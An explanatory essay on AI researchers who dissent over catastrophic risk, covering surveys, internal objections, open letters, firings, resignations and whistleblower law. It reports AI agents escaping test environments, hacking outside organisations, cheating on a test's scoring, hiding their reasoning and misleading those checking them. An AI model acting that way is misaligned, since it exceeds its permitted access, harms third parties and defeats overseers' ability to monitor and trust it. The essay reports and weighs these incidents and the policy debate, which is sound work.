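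Other answers suggest that the numbers are rough. In the 2022 survey, according to Nolan, the typical estimate was 5% for extinction or something similarly bad from AI in general, but 10% when the question specified that people lost control of the AI. The second estimate can't consistently be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Answers about timing are also inconsistent. In 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't give a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a larger gap, of more than 69 years, in an earlier survey.

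A single probability can also hide how little someone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. You know that one of its six sides has a star and that three others might. You could answer 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked how plausible a star is. Some of the disagreement about AI may arise this way, with sceptics reporting the risk that the evidence establishes and worried researchers reporting the risk it doesn't rule out.

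Researchers can at least test narrower predictions. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat on it, according to SMARTmania. A worried researcher could say she had expected this kind of behaviour, and a sceptic could say the agents were only trying to pass a test. If both had written down beforehand what they expected such agents to do, one might now have a reason to change her estimate.

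## What dissenting AI researchers have done, and what followed

AI researchers who think their employers are taking too much risk have argued with colleagues, signed open letters, consulted outside experts and resigned. It is hard to tell what this achieved. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of test environments at several companies and hacked into other organisations. Executives, researchers and politicians reacted to these incidents, so a company that slowed down after an employee's warning might have slowed down anyway.

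### Objecting inside the company

In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, suggested to its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company "pivot to safety" and push less hard to ship new products. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo recalled that Altman claimed to agree but very little changed. Kokotajlo was far more worried than most researchers, and in 2024 he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity at 70%.

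By November 2026, many more people were objecting. The news site Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes staff who worried that the companies' unreleased models were too powerful ever to release safely.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the employees' two main technical worries. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to earn the reward by cheating or getting round its safety restrictions. Some of the most advanced models seemed to hide their reasoning, or gave misleading explanations that would satisfy the people checking them. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us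 successfully", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Some employees thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The objectors may no longer be in the minority about the risk. In AI Impacts' latest survey, from December 2024, 51% of the researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. But stopping all training is a much stronger demand, and Axios's interviews can't show how many employees support it, because two dozen people are a small share of the staff and those who talk to reporters about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues. Either company could find out by polling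 its staff anonymously, asking separately about the size of the risk and whether to stop.

If most of the staff want to stop and executives carry on, the executives have overruled a majority judgment. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. That view is hard to reconcile with Amodei's 25% estimate. He and the objectors may disagree mainly about whether stopping would help if Anthropic's rivals continued.

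Both companies have slowed some of their work. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, six days before the Axios report, that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also introduced Control Room, a system that lets staff track the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop dangerous ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security.

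Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That was a more direct reason to hold it back than internal objections, and a company can act more easily on a failed test than on an employee's estimate. Internal objectors may still deserve some of the credit, since somebody had to design the tests and insist that the results counted, but outsiders can't see who did.

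Wiblin thinks staff objections have a remarkably good track record for the effort involved, partly because AI companies are afraid of losing talented people. He wants Anthropic's staff to object to a federal bill that the company drafted and privately circulated. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a court that the model posed an imminent risk. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, so its employees can't take all the credit for that promise.

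Objecting internally can also be risky. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

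### Signing a joint letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the dangers they feared weren't illegal yet. They asked AI companies to:

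- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid former staff to criticise them;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and with regulators;
- allow open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who go public after the official channels have failed them.

Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the requirement. This is one of the clearest successes of any AI dissenter. He didn't have to persuade anyone of his 70% estimate, because he was objecting to a specific contract term that looked bad as soon as the public heard about it.

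The letter's own effect is harder to trace. One of its main complaints was that AI staff who report dangers that aren't illegal lack protection, and in May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect them. But Congress had also seen other evidence by then, and it still hasn't passed the bill.

The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026 had about a hundred times as many signers. Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300 and KEYT at nearly 1,400. All were employees of AI companies, and they wanted a way to slow AI development deliberately so that safety research could keep up. Signing is probably safer than objecting alone, since no company could easily fire so many people. But 1,300 signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,300 separate analyses, because people can see which of their colleagues have signed. Also, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could support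 the request as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to concerns like these. But both companies were investigating break-ins by their own models at the time, which was reason enough to pause. In September, Amodei and Altman also took up the idea of "pacing" AI development. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released. Wright thinks the profit motive has so far prevented any large-scale slowdown. The letter seems to have influenced executives' public statements more than their companies' work.

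### Talking to outside experts

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The background is a dispute about chain of thought, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. Researchers read it to catch models misbehaving. In 2025 Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, arguing that companies should preserve researchers' ability to do this.

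In summer 2026, staff at some AI companies discussed building models that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid this. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

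Meanwhile, OpenAI had let METR, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, investigate one of the hacking incidents. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's system and on the private messaging app Signal.

On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that a new OpenAI model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspect and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three into meetings at the same hour and fired them.

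OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It didn't specify the breach, but said it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

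The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but "talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a similar account from Balesni, who said OpenAI thought he was speaking too much to outside safety groups. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny leaking anything, and so does Greenblatt.

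An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI has evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, or whether it wanted to get rid of three critics. It does have a good reason to guard its designs. If a company has found a way to make models more capable but harder to monitor, a leak could help its rivals copy the method, which is what the researchers were trying to prevent. A leak also can't be undone, so the unilateralist's curse applies to it more than to an internal proposal.

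But the three researchers don't seem to have been in the minority about the risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. After the firings, OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers that companies must preserve the ability to monitor their models. The open dispute is about what employees may discuss with outsiders and how, and an employee with permission to talk to an outside expert can still get into trouble over which app she used.

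Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand, and he has an interest in saying it. But such fear would make sense even if the company was right to fire the three, because employees who don't know what they did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI had also fired two other researchers with a background in AI safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024. These firings could mean that the company punishes safety researchers, or that safety researchers have more reason than most staff to talk to outsiders.

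The three feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to drop METR. In a letter described by Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It later said it had run a trial with METR and Redwood, although METR said the company had redacted some of what it could share. Altman had promised this kind of access on 12 September, before the firings, so the letter did not lead to the promise, though it may have made the promise harder to break.

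### Resigning with a public warning

Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people until he resigned in May 2024. He made a specific, easily checked complaint that his team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI still shut the team down within days and moved its work into other groups, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

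More researchers left with warnings in February 2026, including one at Anthropic who planned to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). The best-known resignations came that autumn:

| Who | Former job | Main claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Research on training models at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Companies are racing to build self-improving AI that could kill everyone | What colleagues say in private; models that can tell when someone is testing them; the hacking incidents |
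| Josh Engels | Safety research at Google DeepMind | AI could cause serious harm within five years | Reports of models hacking, hiding their actions and manipulating people |
| Bilal Chughtai | Safety research at Google DeepMind | AI could kill everyone, and time may be running out | Rapid progress since 2022; the incidents at OpenAI; how little anyone knows about controlling AI |
| David Robinson | Transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | OpenAI isn't careful enough | Its reliance on trial and error; its failure to contain its own models |

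Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Hubinger and Marks publicly supported him, which is good evidence that the belief is common at Anthropic but much weaker evidence that it is true. If Coxon became worried by listening to his colleagues, treating his opinion as independent of theirs would count some of the same reasoning twice.

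He was also less critical of Anthropic's conduct than his post might suggest. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports him saying that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. The two statements are consistent if he thinks joining the race is irresponsible even for a careful company.

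Engels and Chughtai worked in the same field at the same company, and most of the evidence they gave was already public. DNA India reports that they resigned within days of Coxon's warning, but it quotes a post dated 12 September in which Engels says he had left three weeks earlier. He therefore decided before Coxon did, which gives Coxon's decision some independent support. Engels was also the most careful of the four about what the incidents showed. He thought that perhaps none of them was a major threat by itself, but that they cast doubt on whether such systems were safe enough to start improving themselves.

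Robinson made the narrowest claim, and he had seen the evidence firsthand. He argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that it should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one mistake from causing a disaster. People who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% could still agree that a company should be able to contain its own experiments. Outsiders could check his claim by examining how the company works, as they could with Lochridge's claim about OceanGate. How much care is enough still depends on how bad a failure could be, and nuclear operators can also set warnings aside, as Fukushima showed. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security and working more with outside testers.

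Coxon lost his Anthropic shares because he resigned after four months, two months before they would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Engels, who had turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic, went to METR to study how AI systems develop bad behaviour and whether existing safeguards work. His move may do more to settle the disagreement than another warning would, because METR can collect evidence that people on both sides could use.

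Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He was fairly junior, and KEYT notes that his warning gained attention after Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him up. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the following weeks Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

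Coxon may not have caused the first three. He told the Wall Street Journal that METR's report on one of the hacking incidents had shocked him, and he resigned only days after it came out. Amodei, Altman and the White House had access to the same report, so it could explain both his resignation and what they did next. OpenAI had also found new incidents. Anthropic had already argued that AI companies need legally enforceable ways to coordinate, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Coxon probably made it harder for executives to say nothing, but it is much less likely that any company stopped a training run because of him.

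### The case against the warnings

Some sceptics think talk of extinction is advertising, because it implies that the product is very powerful. Fortune (2026) reports this suspicion and Coxon's denial that his post was a "marketing stunt". In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. Coxon's lost shares suggest that he is too. But people can give up a great deal for a mistaken belief, so their sincerity doesn't show that the danger is real.

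Albergotti also gives a technical reason for doubt. AI systems can do brilliant work and still fail at very simple tasks, so people may have to supervise them for a long time, and progress may be gradual enough to manage. This argument has weakened since 2025, because agents have carried out complicated hacks that nobody asked for, which shows that a system can be dangerous without being reliable. But human extinction would take much more than a successful hack, and the people who resigned gave little detail about how AI hacking would lead to it. Wright, who is sympathetic to them, calls most of the warnings "pretty vague". Coxon's claim that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030 is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

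Trump described calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX" that would help China. He has a point about competition, since a pause prevents less harm if a rival carries on. But this objection applies to one company or country stopping alone, and many of the dissenters want companies or governments to slow down together. Coxon thinks fear of competitors can become excessive and help to justify pushing ahead.

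Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, regards the fears as a distraction. He says AI companies should shut down if their models prove unsafe, and that they would face enormous legal liability for any damage. Liability gives a company good reason to prevent accidents it would survive, but it is a poor deterrent against a disaster that would leave nobody to sue. Nvidia also makes its money by selling chips to the companies Huang is defending.

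Critics can also point to earlier false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating program, but withheld the full version. According to The Blaze, the company warned that people could use it to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The warning about GPT-2 itself was probably a false alarm. Little went wrong even after the full model was out and anyone could use it, so the staged release can't explain the lack of harm. GPT-2 was too weak to be much of a threat, and better models soon replaced it. The general worry was sound, though, because later systems can produce misleading text cheaply and in bulk. The precaution was also mild enough, a nine-month delay of one research model, that OpenAI would have been right to take it even for a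 fairly small chance of serious misuse.

OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 is a poor guide to the warnings of 2026. The company's leaders issued it themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often dissenting employees are right. They were also guessing what people might do with a model, whereas the researchers who resigned could point to things that models had already done. The GPT-2 case does show that experts who know a system well can overestimate its danger.

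### Which warnings the law protects

Most American whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking. It does little for a researcher who thinks that a legal system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only for government employees. Sayidali and colleagues say that private-sector protections apply only to reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations.

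California's SB 53 goes further by protecting some warnings about AI even if nobody has broken the law. The danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it protects reports to the authorities or within the company, but not posts on social media. It also requires the largest developers to give those employees an anonymous way to report internally.

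Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply the "substantial and specific" standard to AI companies without requiring a catastrophe on that scale. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill would cover current and former employees and contractors. It would also treat a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger as a violation that staff could report. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in September, but it was still pending in early November.

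In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the bill's contents at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Under these proposals, an employee would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. She wouldn't have to be right or have most of her colleagues agree with her. But if nine equally qualified colleagues had looked at the same evidence and disagreed, the company's lawyers would certainly use that to argue that her belief was unreasonable. The word "specific" may be a bigger obstacle. An employee who reports that a particular model hid its reasoning in a particular test has described a specific danger, but one who reports a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade may not have, even though the harm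 she fears is far greater.

California's protections may not last either. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would replace the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

Companies have internal channels too, but staff have to rely on the company's word. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and the company says it encourages fierce internal debate. But in that statement it doesn't promise dissenting staff a review by people outside their chain of command or a written answer to their objection, both of which an NRC employee can demand.
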